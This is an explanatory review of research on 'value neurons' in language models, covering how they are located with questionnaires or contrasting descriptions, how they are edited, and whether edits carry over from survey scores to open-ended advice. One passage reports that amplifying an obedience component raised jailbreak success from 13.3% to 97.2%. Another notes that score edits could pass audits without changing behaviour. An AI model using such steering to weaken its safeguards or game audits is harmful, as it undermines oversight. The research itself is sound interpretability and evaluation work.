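# Whether value neurons found through questionnaires govern a language model's behaviour in open-ended scenarios

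## Questionnaires, neurons and the question of transfer

Value neurons are single units inside a language model whose activity or output is associated with a particular human value, such as security or achievement. Researchers look for them using psychological questionnaires and the theories behind them. They then turn the units up or down while the model runs and check whether its answers change. Nearly all of this work uses open models, whose internals anyone can download and edit, and most of the models have 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

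Suppose, as a typical case, that a researcher finds the neurons associated with security in one of these models and amplifies them. The model's rating of a statement about the importance of living in secure surroundings rises from 3 to 5 out of 6. A user then tells the altered model that she has a permanent job at an insurance company and that a friend has offered her a job at a start-up with eight months of money left, and she asks what to do. Her question involves no rating scale, so the question of transfer is whether the model now advises her to stay where she is.

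Transfer is the extent to which a change that shifts a model's questionnaire answers also shifts what it advises, chooses and does. No published study seems to have tested this fully by locating neurons with survey items and then altering the same neurons while the model gives advice, responds to dilemmas and carries out longer tasks. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) located neurons with the items of a personality questionnaire and altered those neurons, but the model only had to output the name of a trait, and the paper left open-ended text to future work. The existing studies are partial tests that differ in what they changed and what they measured.

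### Schwartz's ten values

Most studies of value neurons take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, matters more to some people than to others, and guides their choices. He derives ten values from the biological needs of individuals, the demands of social interaction and the survival needs of groups, and sorts these values into four higher-order categories.

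| Higher-order group | Value | Central goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting for oneself |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty and challenge |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success that shows competence |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
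| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society |
| Conservation | Conformity | Holding back what would upset others or break rules |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, are compatible, while values on opposite sides conflict, as security does with self-direction and stimulation. He reports evidence for this arrangement from samples in 67 nations. According to Schwartz, a person's actions depend on the balance among all the values relevant to a situation. The start-up offer involves at least security, stimulation and achievement, so a model with a stronger leaning towards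 security could still recommend the job if the other two outweighed it.

Schwartz's definition of a value implies transfer, because a value must apply across situations. A tendency that appeared only on questionnaires would therefore not be a value in his sense.

### The questionnaires

The Schwartz Value Survey names single values, such as social justice, and asks how important each one is as a guiding principle in the respondent's life. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is more concrete. Each item describes a person, and the respondent judges the likeness. Item 5 of the 21-item version that Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, drew up for the European Social Survey measures security. It opens with "It is important to him to live in secure surroundings" and adds that he "avoids anything that might endanger his safety". The respondent then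 answers the question "How much like you is this person?" on this scale:

| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 6 | Very much like me |
| 5 | Like me |
| 4 | Somewhat like me |
| 3 | A little like me |
| 2 | Not like me |
| 1 | Not like me at all |

The PVQ needs little adaptation for use with a language model. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models a 57-item revision of it, which divides the ten values into 19 with three items each. The models received all the items in one prompt and were told to answer in numbers, without explanation. The researchers scored each value by averaging its three items and subtracting the average over all items. This is also standard practice with human respondents, since some people rate everything high. The subtraction matters for neuron experiments because an edit that made a model agree more with every portrait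 would raise its raw security score without making security more important relative to the other values.

Schwartz addresses the concern that people don't act on the values they report in such ratings by listing many behaviours that correlate with value scores in the expected way, including voting, choice of university subject and environmental behaviour. But the correlations can be weak. Among 3,210 South Africans, the strongest correlation between any of the ten values and alcohol use was −0.18, for tradition, and the correlation for security was −0.06. A single conversation in which a model's behaviour didn't match its security score would therefore show little about transfer, and a fair test needs many situations.

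This research also uses two other kinds of questionnaire. The Big Five inventories measure personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. Harada and Hamada used the BFI-2 edition, in which people rate 60 short statements on a five-point scale. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people say which considerations bear on whether an act is right or wrong, and how far they agree with a set of moral statements. Their answers give scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

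### What a neuron does

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. This running list is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from other tokens. The rest is the feed-forward or MLP part, and this is where the neurons are. In the notation of Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, slightly simplified, its output is

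F = W₂ · σ(W₁ · x)

where x is the stream as this part of the layer receives it, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights from training, and σ is a function that lets positive inputs through and flattens most negative ones. A neuron is one row of W₁ together with the matching column of W₂. The row determines what the neuron responds to: multiplying it with x and applying σ gives a single number, the neuron's activation. The column determines what the neuron writes. If a₁ is the activation of the first neuron and w₁ its column, and so on, the formula becomes a plain sum,

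F = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

and this sum is what the layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose the stream had only two numbers and a neuron's column were (0.2, −0.1). At an activation of 3 the neuron adds (0.6, −0.3). Doubling the activation adds (1.2, −0.6), which is twice as much in the same direction. Later layers read the altered stream, and the last step turns it into probabilities for the next token. (Llama, Qwen and Gemma models compute the activation from two rows instead of one, but the writing works in the same way.) Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 such neurons in every layer.

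The formula also shows why transfer is not automatic. An activation depends on x, and x depends on the text, so a neuron that responds strongly to the portrait of a cautious man may stay near zero on a message about a start-up. Even if it responds to both, later layers can use its output differently. The extra push also only has to change a 3 to a 5 on the questionnaire, while in a letter of advice it has to shape a response of hundreds of tokens.

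Localisation, the procedure that picks out value neurons, can start from a neuron's activity or its output. Harada and Hamada rank neurons by how well their activations separate the items for one trait from all other items. Su and colleagues compare activations on prompts that describe opposite values. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, instead start from the output and select neurons whose columns point along a direction associated with the value.

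These rules produce very different lists of neurons. Su and colleagues selected fewer than 0.4% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest group that Han and colleagues found grew from 5,663 neurons to 36,929 as they loosened the cut-off. Some of their security neurons do respond to institutional risk and safety, according to automatic descriptions, but only 5 to 9% of the neurons they selected had descriptions with a recognisable value meaning. The term "value neuron" therefore describes how a neuron was selected, and its function is not yet established.

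### Reading, changing and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained to tell from a model's activations which concept a text involves, without altering the model. Harada and Hamada's probes could identify the trait behind a questionnaire item with high accuracy from about a fifth of the way through the network. This proves that the information is present at that depth, but not that the model uses it, because a classifier can detect information that later layers don't use. Han and colleagues' probes detected value expression almost perfectly, yet pushing the Qwen model's activations along the direction the probe had learned raised PVQ scores by 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for a direction obtained by simple averaging, which was worse for detection.

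An intervention changes a model's activations while it runs but leaves the prompt and weights unchanged. If the output then differs, the altered activations caused the difference. Reading activations without changing them cannot establish this. Any large disturbance might change the output, so researchers should also alter an equal number of random neurons for comparison. Su and colleagues did this and found that altering random neurons had little effect on the scores.

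The form of the intervention also matters. Su and colleagues amplify neurons by multiplying their activations, which has no effect on a neuron whose activation is zero. Harada and Hamada overwrite the activation with an extreme value from the neuron's own range, which takes effect whatever the text is about. Multiplication could therefore fail on the start-up question merely because the neurons were inactive there.

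A steering vector bypasses individual neurons. Han and colleagues average the residual stream over responses that express a value, subtract the average over responses that do not, and add the resulting vector v to the stream h at every token:

h′ = h + α · v

The number α sets the steering strength. Too large an α damages the model in general, so the researchers chose the largest value that lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by fewer than five points. Steering with vectors from responses the model had given without any instruction about values raised English PVQ scores by 1.86 points on average. Such a result shows that the direction v affects the output, but not which neurons, if any, write in that direction without intervention. Much of the evidence on open-ended behaviour comes from steering vectors, so it bears only indirectly on value neurons.

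An intervention also proves an effect only on the output that was measured. If amplifying neurons raises security ratings, those neurons are a cause of the ratings, but whether they also affect the advice to the woman at the insurance company has to be measured separately.

### Advice, dilemmas and agentic tasks

In an open-ended scenario, the model responds in its own words or actions rather than on a scale. The start-up question, which calls for free-form advice, is an example. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares such advice with the model's stated values. The model first marks, for each of Schwartz's ten values, whether advice to a given user should encourage it, discourage it or do neither, and then writes the advice to that user. Both answers concern the same situation, so a change of subject cannot explain a mismatch between them.

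In role-play dilemmas, the model says what it would do when values conflict, often while playing a particular person. Han and colleagues used a model to write 2,973 dilemmas on thirty topics, from family to finance, and told it never to name the value at stake. This removes a cue that many questionnaire items contain.

In an agentic task, the model takes a series of actions in an environment, and each action affects what comes next. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, for example, uses text adventure games to record power-seeking and ethical violations. In the security case, an agent in charge of the user's job search might stop applying to start-ups without giving any rating or advice. A small leaning could build up over many steps or disappear.

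Open-ended replies come without a scale, so researchers usually have an LLM judge, a second language model, rate how strongly each reply expresses a value. Su and colleagues had their judge give 1 to 5 points and averaged ten runs. Han and colleagues showed theirs the replies from before and after the intervention and asked which expressed the value more, allowing ties. Their instructions tell the judge to consider intent and behaviour rather than keywords, but a reply that dwells on safety and then recommends the start-up might still beat one that briefly recommends staying put. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, avoid judges for this purpose because they consider such labelling too error-prone. They measure the probability a model assigns to ready-made replies to real user queries, and use a study with 681 human raters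 to link those replies to particular values.

### Why surveys of models depend on the answer

Surveys have become a common way to audit models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) covers 23 closed and 83 open models with about 31.8 million queries and converts the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. *GYROval* (2026) lists many other studies, including one that gave the full Schwartz Value Survey to 30 models. Some researchers also use surveys to adjust models. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses survey ratings as a training signal and tests whether the shift carries over to behaviour. Surveys are attractive because behavioural tests cover only a small part of the settings a model will meet, as *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) points out. But the same paper found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers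 did.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for values in eight open models. Two versions of the PVQ gave similar rankings of the ten values, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between either version and the models' response tendencies on real user queries was only about 0.3. They argue that this is partly because questionnaire items make it obvious which value they measure, so a model can recognise it and give the approved answer.

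Neuron edits make this gap more important. If the neurons encode a disposition, a short survey gives developers an easy way to influence a model's behaviour, but an edit meant to correct one score may also change the model's advice in ways nobody intended. If they encode only an answering style, a developer could raise a model's security score, pass an audit because of it, and release a model that still gives the woman at the insurance company the same advice as before.

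## Neurons found by contrasting opposite value descriptions

Su and colleagues doubted that questionnaires were a good way to find value neurons. Their example is a PVQ portrait of a woman who wants a lot of money and expensive things. They argue that a model will answer such an item with a number or a stock reply, and that neither reveals its underlying values. Their method, ValueLocate, uses the values from the Schwartz Value Survey but searches for the neurons while the model deals with everyday dilemmas. They tried the edited models on questionnaires only afterwards.

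### Building ValueInsight

The method needs text that expresses a value and matching text that expresses its opposite. Su and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write both, along with situational questions. The resulting dataset, ValueInsight, contains 640 value descriptions and 15,000 questions across Schwartz's four higher-order groups of values.

Each description addresses the reader as "you" and portrays a person in at least fifty words. GPT-4o received the keywords for a group, which for conservation include family security, obedience and respect for tradition. It then wrote 80 portraits of someone who holds the value and 80 of someone who holds the opposite. It was instructed not to use the keywords, so a portrait of a cautious person might mention savings and locked doors but not security.

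Each question is at least a hundred words long, sets up a dilemma on a topic such as family or the arts, and asks what the respondent thinks or would do. In a second pass, GPT-4o revised every question to bring out the respondent's level of one particular value and removed loaded words such as "honest". This makes the questions sensitive to that value, but it also makes them like survey items, because each is designed to measure a value, unlike a user's question about a job offer.

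To find the neurons, the researchers put a description of a value before a question and told the model to "forget who you are and fully immerse yourself in the value described". If the start-up offer were one of the questions, the model would answer it sometimes as a person who prizes stability and sometimes as one who doesn't care for it.

### Selecting neurons by activation difference

For each prompt, the researchers add up a neuron's activations a over the T tokens of the input:

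m = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T

The neuron counts as active on that prompt if m is above zero. Its activation probability p is the share of all N prompts on which it is active:

p = (number of prompts with m > 0) / N

They calculate this once for prompts with the value's description (p⁺) and once for prompts with the opposite description (p⁻), and take the difference:

δ = p⁺ − p⁻

A neuron with a δ of at least 0.03 counts as supporting the value, and one with a δ of −0.03 or less counts as opposing it. For example, a neuron that is active on 62% of the conservation prompts and 56% of the prompts with the opposite description would have a δ of 0.06. It would count as a conservation neuron even though it is also active on most of the opposite prompts.

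The rule does not measure how strongly a neuron responds. A neuron that is weakly active on every opposite prompt and ten times as active on every conservation prompt has a δ of zero. The threshold of three percentage points is also low. ValueInsight has about 3,750 questions per group. With that many independent prompts on each side, a neuron that was active half the time regardless of the description would show a gap this large about once in a hundred cases. Using the same questions on both sides would make these chance gaps rarer. Su and colleagues report no significance test, so the evidence that these neurons matter has to come from changing them.

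A further difficulty is that the formula sums over the input, which consists of the description and the question. A neuron can therefore qualify because it responds to a description of a cautious person, regardless of what the model then generates.

### The two halves of the edit

To strengthen a value, ValueLocate replaces each activation a with a new one, a′:

| Neuron | New activation |
|---|---|
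| Supports the value (δ ≥ 0.03) | a′ = a · (1 + δ · γ) |
| Opposes the value (δ ≤ −0.03) | a′ = min(0, a) |
| All others | a′ = a |

The scaling factor γ is 2.0 in the main experiments. To weaken a value, the researchers swap the first two rules.

The neuron in the example has δ = 0.06, so the edit multiplies its activation by 1 + 0.06 × 2 = 1.12. An activation of 3 rises to 3.36, while an opposing neuron's activation of 3 drops to 0. The edit thus adds 0.36 times the first neuron's column to the residual stream and subtracts 3 times the opposing neuron's column, a multiplier about eight times as large. Doubling an activation would require a δ of 0.5, for instance from a neuron active on 80% of the prompts for the value and 30% of those against it.

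The suppression probably accounts for most of the effect, unless the supporting neurons are far more numerous or have much larger gaps than this. Su and colleagues did not test suppression and amplification separately. But scores rose steadily as they increased γ, which affects only the amplification, so the amplification must contribute something. A run with γ set to zero would apply only the suppression and show how much the amplification adds.

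A model could score higher on conservation because the edit silenced neurons that promote risk or novelty, while hardly changing the neurons that respond to safety. The edit would then affect the advice about the start-up only if the silenced neurons would otherwise have been active on the user's message.

### Results on four models

Su and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested them on 100 ValueInsight questions for each of the four groups. They included no value description in these prompts, and asked the model to imagine being "a real person rather than a language model" and to answer from its authentic thoughts and emotions.

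The LLM judge scored the answers with G-EVAL, which averages the possible ratings from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. If the judge gives a probability of 0.7 to a rating of 5 and 0.3 to a rating of 4, the score is 4.7.

The researchers compared ValueLocate with three existing methods for finding neurons, none of them designed for values. LPIP locates neurons that contribute to factual predictions, QRNCA locates neurons relevant to a particular query, and CGVST locates neurons involved in a particular task. Each cell in the table shows the score after strengthening the value with ValueLocate, followed by the best score among the other three methods.

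| Model | Openness to change | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.68 / 4.42 | 4.60 / 4.30 | 4.15 / 3.85 | 4.08 / 3.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.65 / 4.52 | 4.65 / 4.55 | 4.22 / 4.22 | 4.22 / 4.05 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 4.80 / 4.28 | 4.65 / 4.35 | 4.18 / 4.05 | 4.15 / 3.95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.55 / 4.45 | 4.78 / 4.65 | 4.35 / 4.08 | 4.28 / 4.32 |

ValueLocate has the highest score in fourteen of the sixteen cases, ties in one and loses one. Su and colleagues attribute the loss to hedonism, which Schwartz's theory places in both self-enhancement and openness to change. When they reversed the edit, ValueLocate produced the lowest score in fourteen cases, with scores between 1.18 and 2.52.

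The tables show the difference between the two edits, but not how far either edit moved a model from its starting point, because they omit scores for the unedited models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.68 on openness to change after strengthening and 2.21 after weakening, a swing of 2.47 points. But the neurons found by LPIP, a method for locating factual knowledge, still produced a swing of 1.80 points. Neurons can evidently have a large effect on value scores without being specific to values.

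Su and colleagues compared value neurons with random neurons, changing between 10 and 50 per group, and scores rose only as the number of value neurons increased. They write that they performed the same manipulations on both sets, but not which δ they gave the random neurons. The size of the amplification depends on δ, and a random neuron will usually have a δ close to zero. If they used each random neuron's own δ, the formula would barely change it, and the control would be less demanding.

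The selected neurons are few, at most 57 in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and most are in the middle of the network, around layer 15. Their distribution across layers looks similar for all four groups. Su and colleagues do not report how many neurons the groups share, or whether strengthening conservation changes the score for openness to change.

A lower threshold selects more neurons and raises the value scores, but it makes the text worse. The researchers chose 3% because text quality, based on GPT-4o's ratings of clarity and grammar, levelled off there while the value scores were still fairly high. They did not check whether the edited models still got facts right or reasoned soundly.

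### The questionnaire scores

The researchers also ran the edited models on the 40-item PVQ and on ValueBench, a collection of items from 44 psychological inventories. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the score after strengthening first and the score after weakening second:

| Value group | ValueInsight | PVQ | ValueBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 / 2.21 | 4.55 / 2.23 | 4.62 / 2.28 |
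| Self-transcendence | 4.60 / 2.30 | 4.48 / 2.38 | 4.54 / 2.32 |
| Conservation | 4.15 / 1.86 | 4.02 / 1.91 | 4.08 / 1.90 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 / 1.20 | 3.95 / 1.23 | 4.02 / 1.28 |

The effect appears to carry over to questionnaires almost completely, but the scores differ from usual questionnaire scores. The same LLM judge scored the model's responses from 1 to 5, without the usual correction for a tendency to rate everything high.

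The gaps between benchmark scores are also strangely regular. In all sixteen combinations of model and value group, the strengthened PVQ score is 0.12 or 0.13 below the ValueInsight score, and the ValueBench score is 0.06 or 0.07 below it. Long dilemmas and one-line survey statements are very different texts, so one would expect the effect to carry over better for some models and values than for others. Su and colleagues do not comment on the regularity. Until someone repeats the experiment, the tables are weak evidence about the size of the effect on questionnaires.

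### An assumed role and the direction of transfer

Even taken at face value, the results mostly show transfer from scenarios to questionnaires, while an audit that infers behaviour from questionnaire answers needs evidence of transfer in the opposite direction. The values came from survey research, but the neurons came from dilemmas that the model answered in an assumed role. The tests of the edit then used questionnaires and more dilemmas from the same dataset, with no separate set held back, so only the questionnaires tested transfer to a new setting.

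Even if neurons found using dilemmas also affect survey answers, neurons found using surveys may not affect answers to dilemmas. For example, a model might have 100 neurons that shape its answers to dilemmas, 40 of which also shape its survey ratings. Another 500 neurons might affect only the ratings, perhaps because they respond to short portraits or to the answer scale. A search that uses dilemmas would find the 100, and changing them would also change the survey scores. A search that uses survey items would find 540 neurons, 500 of which have no effect on answers to dilemmas.

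The assumed role raises a separate problem. Han and colleagues class ValueLocate as a method for *prompted* values, which a model expresses because it is instructed to, as opposed to *intrinsic* values, which it expresses without instruction. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found neurons specific to each kind. The prompted-value neurons tended to respond to explicit definitions and stock keywords, such as "warning" and "threat" for security, while the intrinsic-value neurons responded more to circumstances, such as personal projects and setbacks for achievement. A message about a permanent job and a start-up with eight months of money describes many circumstances but may contain none of the keywords.

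Han and colleagues also found that prompting adds a component common to all ten values, which makes a model more obedient to instructions. Strengthening this component in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the success rate of prompts designed to extract harmful answers from 13.3% to 97.2% on one benchmark. ValueLocate should be less affected by this component than a comparison between prompted and unprompted answers, because the model follows a role instruction in both conditions it compares, so general obedience largely cancels out in δ. It is still sensitive to the wording of the portraits, which differs between the two conditions.

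A search based on roles can still find neurons that affect behaviour outside the role. Han and colleagues identified many neurons common to prompted and intrinsic expression, and amplifying these often had a larger effect than amplifying neurons specific to one or the other. ValueLocate's tests also suggest this, because the scores changed even though the test prompts described no value. But those prompts still had the model play a person and describe what it would do itself. Su and colleagues did not test the advice it would give to somebody else.

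### The earlier method for personality

ValueLocate closely follows NPTI, a method that Deng, Tang and colleagues (2025) developed for the Big Five personality traits in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*. Their dataset, PersonalityBench, is closer to a questionnaire than ValueInsight is, because ChatGPT wrote the PersonalityBench questions from behaviours listed in the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item personality inventory. An item such as "Make friends easily" became a dilemma about a particular situation. The model is never shown the original items or asked to rate them.

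| Step | NPTI | ValueLocate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for localisation | 180,000 | 15,000 |
| Where it counts activity | Tokens the model generates | The input sequence |
| Threshold for δ | 10 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Neurons selected | About 20,000 per trait in Llama-3-8B | Fewer than 0.4% per layer in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Supporting neurons | Adds an amount to the activation | Multiplies the activation |
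| Opposing neurons | Cuts to zero or below | Cuts to zero or below |
| Open-ended test questions | Based on a separate dataset, SocialIQA | From ValueInsight |

Two of these differences favour NPTI as a test of open-ended behaviour. It counts a neuron's activity while the model writes its answer, so a neuron cannot qualify merely by responding to the description. Its amplification also works on neurons that are inactive. For a supporting neuron, the new activation is

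a′ = a + γ · a₉₅ · f(δ)

where a₉₅ is a high value from the neuron's own range (the 95th percentile) and f is a weight that grows from 0 to 1 as the gap gets larger:

f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15)))

A neuron that is active on 40% of the tokens in extraverted answers and 28% of those in introverted ones would have a δ of 0.12 and a weight of about 0.43. With a₉₅ = 2 and the researchers' γ of 1.4, the edit would add about 1.2 to the neuron's activation, even if the activation was zero. The neuron from the earlier example, with a δ of 0.06, would not pass NPTI's threshold.

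Deng and colleagues tested the edits on about 90 questions per trait. ChatGPT rated how strongly each answer showed the trait from 1 to 5, and they added the results for the high and low directions, so the maximum is 10. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPTI averaged 9.43. A prompt with a detailed description of the personality scored the same, and fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, scored 9.61. Five human judges ranked answers to 200 questions and placed NPTI slightly ahead of both. This is fairly good evidence that neurons found using open-ended answers affect open-ended answers to new questions, at least when the model speaks as a person about its own choices.

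Reports of the method's side effects differ widely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Deng and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 77.9% to 73.8% in the worst case. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the method on the same model with the same γ in *DPN-LE*, and accuracy fell from 75.4% by 5 to 66 percentage points, depending on the trait and direction. Their paper does not explain the discrepancy. If the larger figures are right, some of these edits damage the model so badly that a change in its advice might have little to do with personality.

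Zheng and colleagues suspected that most of the edited neurons were unnecessary, so they kept only those whose activation differed greatly between high-trait and low-trait text, both in absolute terms and relative to the neuron's normal variation. This cut the number from about 21,700 to about 710 per direction, while the trait score fell only from 9.43 to 9.11. Fluency fell more, from 9.86 to 9.08. In one published example about a conflict at work, the edit changed the substance of the answer as well as its tone. The low-agreeableness answer was to tell the colleagues to deal with it, and the high-agreeableness answer was mediation.

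Their data also show a weakness in selecting neurons by activation difference. In one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 40.5% of neurons showed a large difference in activation between high-openness and low-openness text, relative to their normal variation. Contrasting descriptions change a text's subject, vocabulary and mood at once, so many neurons will respond to the contrast without helping to produce the trait.

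### Searching with survey answers

No published study appears to have located value neurons using items from the PVQ or the Schwartz Value Survey. Harada and Hamada used real questionnaire items, but to study personality. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) selects neurons for Schwartz's values by how well their output matches a probe's direction.

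Other recent work uses different material, studies a different part of the network, or both. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard set of short moral scenarios from psychology to extract directions in the residual stream. It then broke these down into features learned by a separate network, so it did not select neurons either. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used rated or labelled answers to find attention heads for honesty, helpfulness and similar qualities. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Suppressing the top 15% of helpfulness heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut the share of helpful answers from 85% to 34%, while suppressing random heads cut it to 77%.

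*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts activations between models fine-tuned towards opposite political leanings. It separates general neurons, which matter on every topic, from neurons that matter on only one. Separating value neurons in a similar way, with questionnaires and advice in place of topics, would come close to showing whether neurons found through questionnaires also govern the advice a model gives.

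The closest thing to a test that goes from questionnaires to open-ended behaviour comes from a method that Deng and colleagues included for comparison. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Personality Activation Search (PAS), which uses people's answers to a 120-item personality questionnaire to find attention heads, then adjusts those heads so that the model answers the longer 300-item version as a given person would. PAS matched 300 real people more closely than a prompt with a detailed personality description did. Its total error in Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 4.41, compared with 7.03 for the prompt, according to figures that Zheng and colleagues reproduce from an earlier version of the NPTI paper.

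On Deng and colleagues' open-ended questions, the order was reversed, with PAS scoring 6.93 out of 10 and the detailed prompt 9.43. The PAS score is less impressive than it looks, because an unedited model scores about 6. Zheng and colleagues measured 5.99 for an unedited Qwen model, which is expected if the low-trait score mirrors the high-trait score. The human judges also ranked PAS last of the five methods they compared.

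Components found through a questionnaire had a strong effect on another questionnaire but a weak one on free answers. This is only suggestive for value neurons, since PAS works on attention heads and personality. The comparison is also uneven, because PAS aims to reproduce real people, most of whom are not extreme, while the open-ended test gives the highest scores to the strongest expression of a trait. A fairer comparison would use survey answers from people at the extremes, or tune the strength of the edit separately for open-ended questions.

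## Recognising a value, rating it and acting on it

A neuron that responds to survey items could help the model recognise what an item is about, influence the rating the model gives, or influence what the model does when the same trait or value matters outside the survey. A search that uses survey items could find all three kinds, but a neuron that only helps with recognition or rating does not govern behaviour in open-ended scenarios.

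One questionnaire item shows the difference. In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John list "Tends to be quiet" as one of twelve extraversion items, along with "Is outgoing, sociable". Agreeing with the first item indicates low extraversion, so the scoring key subtracts its rating on the five-point scale from 6. It does the same for half the items of every trait.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on both statements and stays near zero on statements about art or tidiness. It responds to the topic of sociability, and its output may help the model name the trait. But it carries no information about whether the person in the statement is sociable, and it may have no effect on ratings at all. Even if amplifying it made the model agree more with both statements, the extraversion score would stay the same:

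| Item | Rating before | Score before | Rating after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is outgoing, sociable" | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| "Tends to be quiet" | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Average | | 3 | | 3 |

To raise the score, the neuron would have to push the two ratings in opposite directions. Even that would not prove that it affects the model's behaviour. If a user asks whether to spend Saturday at a colleague's party or at home, the neuron may well be active because the question is about sociability, but it could be equally active whichever option the model recommends.

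The PVQ has no reversed items. Every portrait describes someone who holds the value, so a neuron that responds to the topic of security would look the same on the PVQ as one that responds to people who care about security.

### Neurons located with sixty statements

Harada and Hamada provide the clearest case of using questionnaire items themselves to locate neurons. They used the 60 statements of the BFI-2 personality questionnaire and studied neurons mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their prompt began "You are a classifier" and told the model to name one of the five traits. The correct answer is "Extraversion" whether a statement describes an outgoing person or a quiet one.

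For each neuron, they recorded the activation at the final token of the input and ranked the 60 statements from the highest activation to the lowest. A perfect extraversion neuron would put the twelve extraversion statements at the top. Average precision measures how close a neuron comes to this. At every rank where an extraversion statement appears, one calculates the share of extraversion statements up to that point, and then averages these shares. Here is an invented ranking of six statements:

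| Rank | Statement | Trait | Share so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Tends to be quiet" | Extraversion | 1/1 |
| 2 | "Is talkative" | Extraversion | 2/2 |
| 3 | "Worries a lot" | Negative emotionality | |
| 4 | "Is full of energy" | Extraversion | 3/4 |
| 5 | "Keeps things neat and tidy" | Conscientiousness | |
| 6 | "Values art and beauty" | Open-mindedness | |

The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 ≈ 0.92. The maximum is 1, and a random ranking of all 60 statements would score about 0.25 on average. The order of the extraversion statements among themselves doesn't affect the score, so this neuron scores 0.92 even though the statement about quietness comes first. The method selects neurons by topic, whereas ValueLocate and the method of Zheng and colleagues contrast opposite descriptions, which would separate the quiet person from the outgoing one.

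The selection rule comes from *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020), which treats every unit of a model as a classifier of sentences. Suau and colleagues used at least 100 positive sentences for each concept, while Harada and Hamada used twelve statements for each trait. Forcing 50 of GPT-2's units to be active, or 0.012% of those analysed, made the model write about football, with words such as "coach" and "shooting". The units that recognised football also made the model write about it, but football is a topic, which a text can express by mentioning it. A reply can be extraverted without mentioning extraversion.

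In Llama-3, the 1,000 most selective neurons for each trait were concentrated in layers 6–11 and 16–19 of 32. The sets for different traits overlapped far less than chance would predict. Agreeable people also tend to be conscientious, yet the neurons for these two traits overlapped relatively little. This is consistent with the neurons sorting statements by subject, but it is weak evidence because the method selects neurons that separate one trait from all the others, which makes little overlap more likely.

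### From the probe to the label

To test the neurons, Harada and Hamada tried to make the model treat a statement about one trait as if it were about another. They set the target trait's neurons to the 99th percentile of their activations on that trait's statements, and the original trait's neurons to the 1st percentile of their activations on statements about other traits. Each trait had only twelve statements, so the 99th percentile is almost the highest activation a neuron reached on any of them.

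They first measured how editing the 30% most selective neurons in layer 16 (about 4,300) changed a probe's classifications. The targeted success rate is the share of statements that the probe assigned to the target trait after the edit. Spillover is the share it assigned to any trait other than the original or the target. They counted only statements that the probe had classified correctly before the edit.

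Boosting the target trait's neurons raised targeted success with little spillover. Suppressing the original trait's neurons mostly moved statements to various other traits, with only about one change in five going to the target. Combining the two edits worked best, with targeted success above 0.8 for some traits.

This result is weaker than it looks because the edit gave thousands of neurons roughly the activations they have on statements about the target trait, and a classifier trained on such activations then assigned the statement to that trait. The result confirms that the neurons contribute to the pattern the classifier detects, but the model itself might not use that pattern.

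The second test measured the model's own answer, and the effects were weaker and less consistent. Targeted success peaked at roughly 50%. Extraversion was the easiest label to produce and had fairly little spillover. For agreeableness and negative emotionality, spillover was about as large as targeted success, and the model often answered "Extraversion" instead. The effects for conscientiousness and open-mindedness were small.

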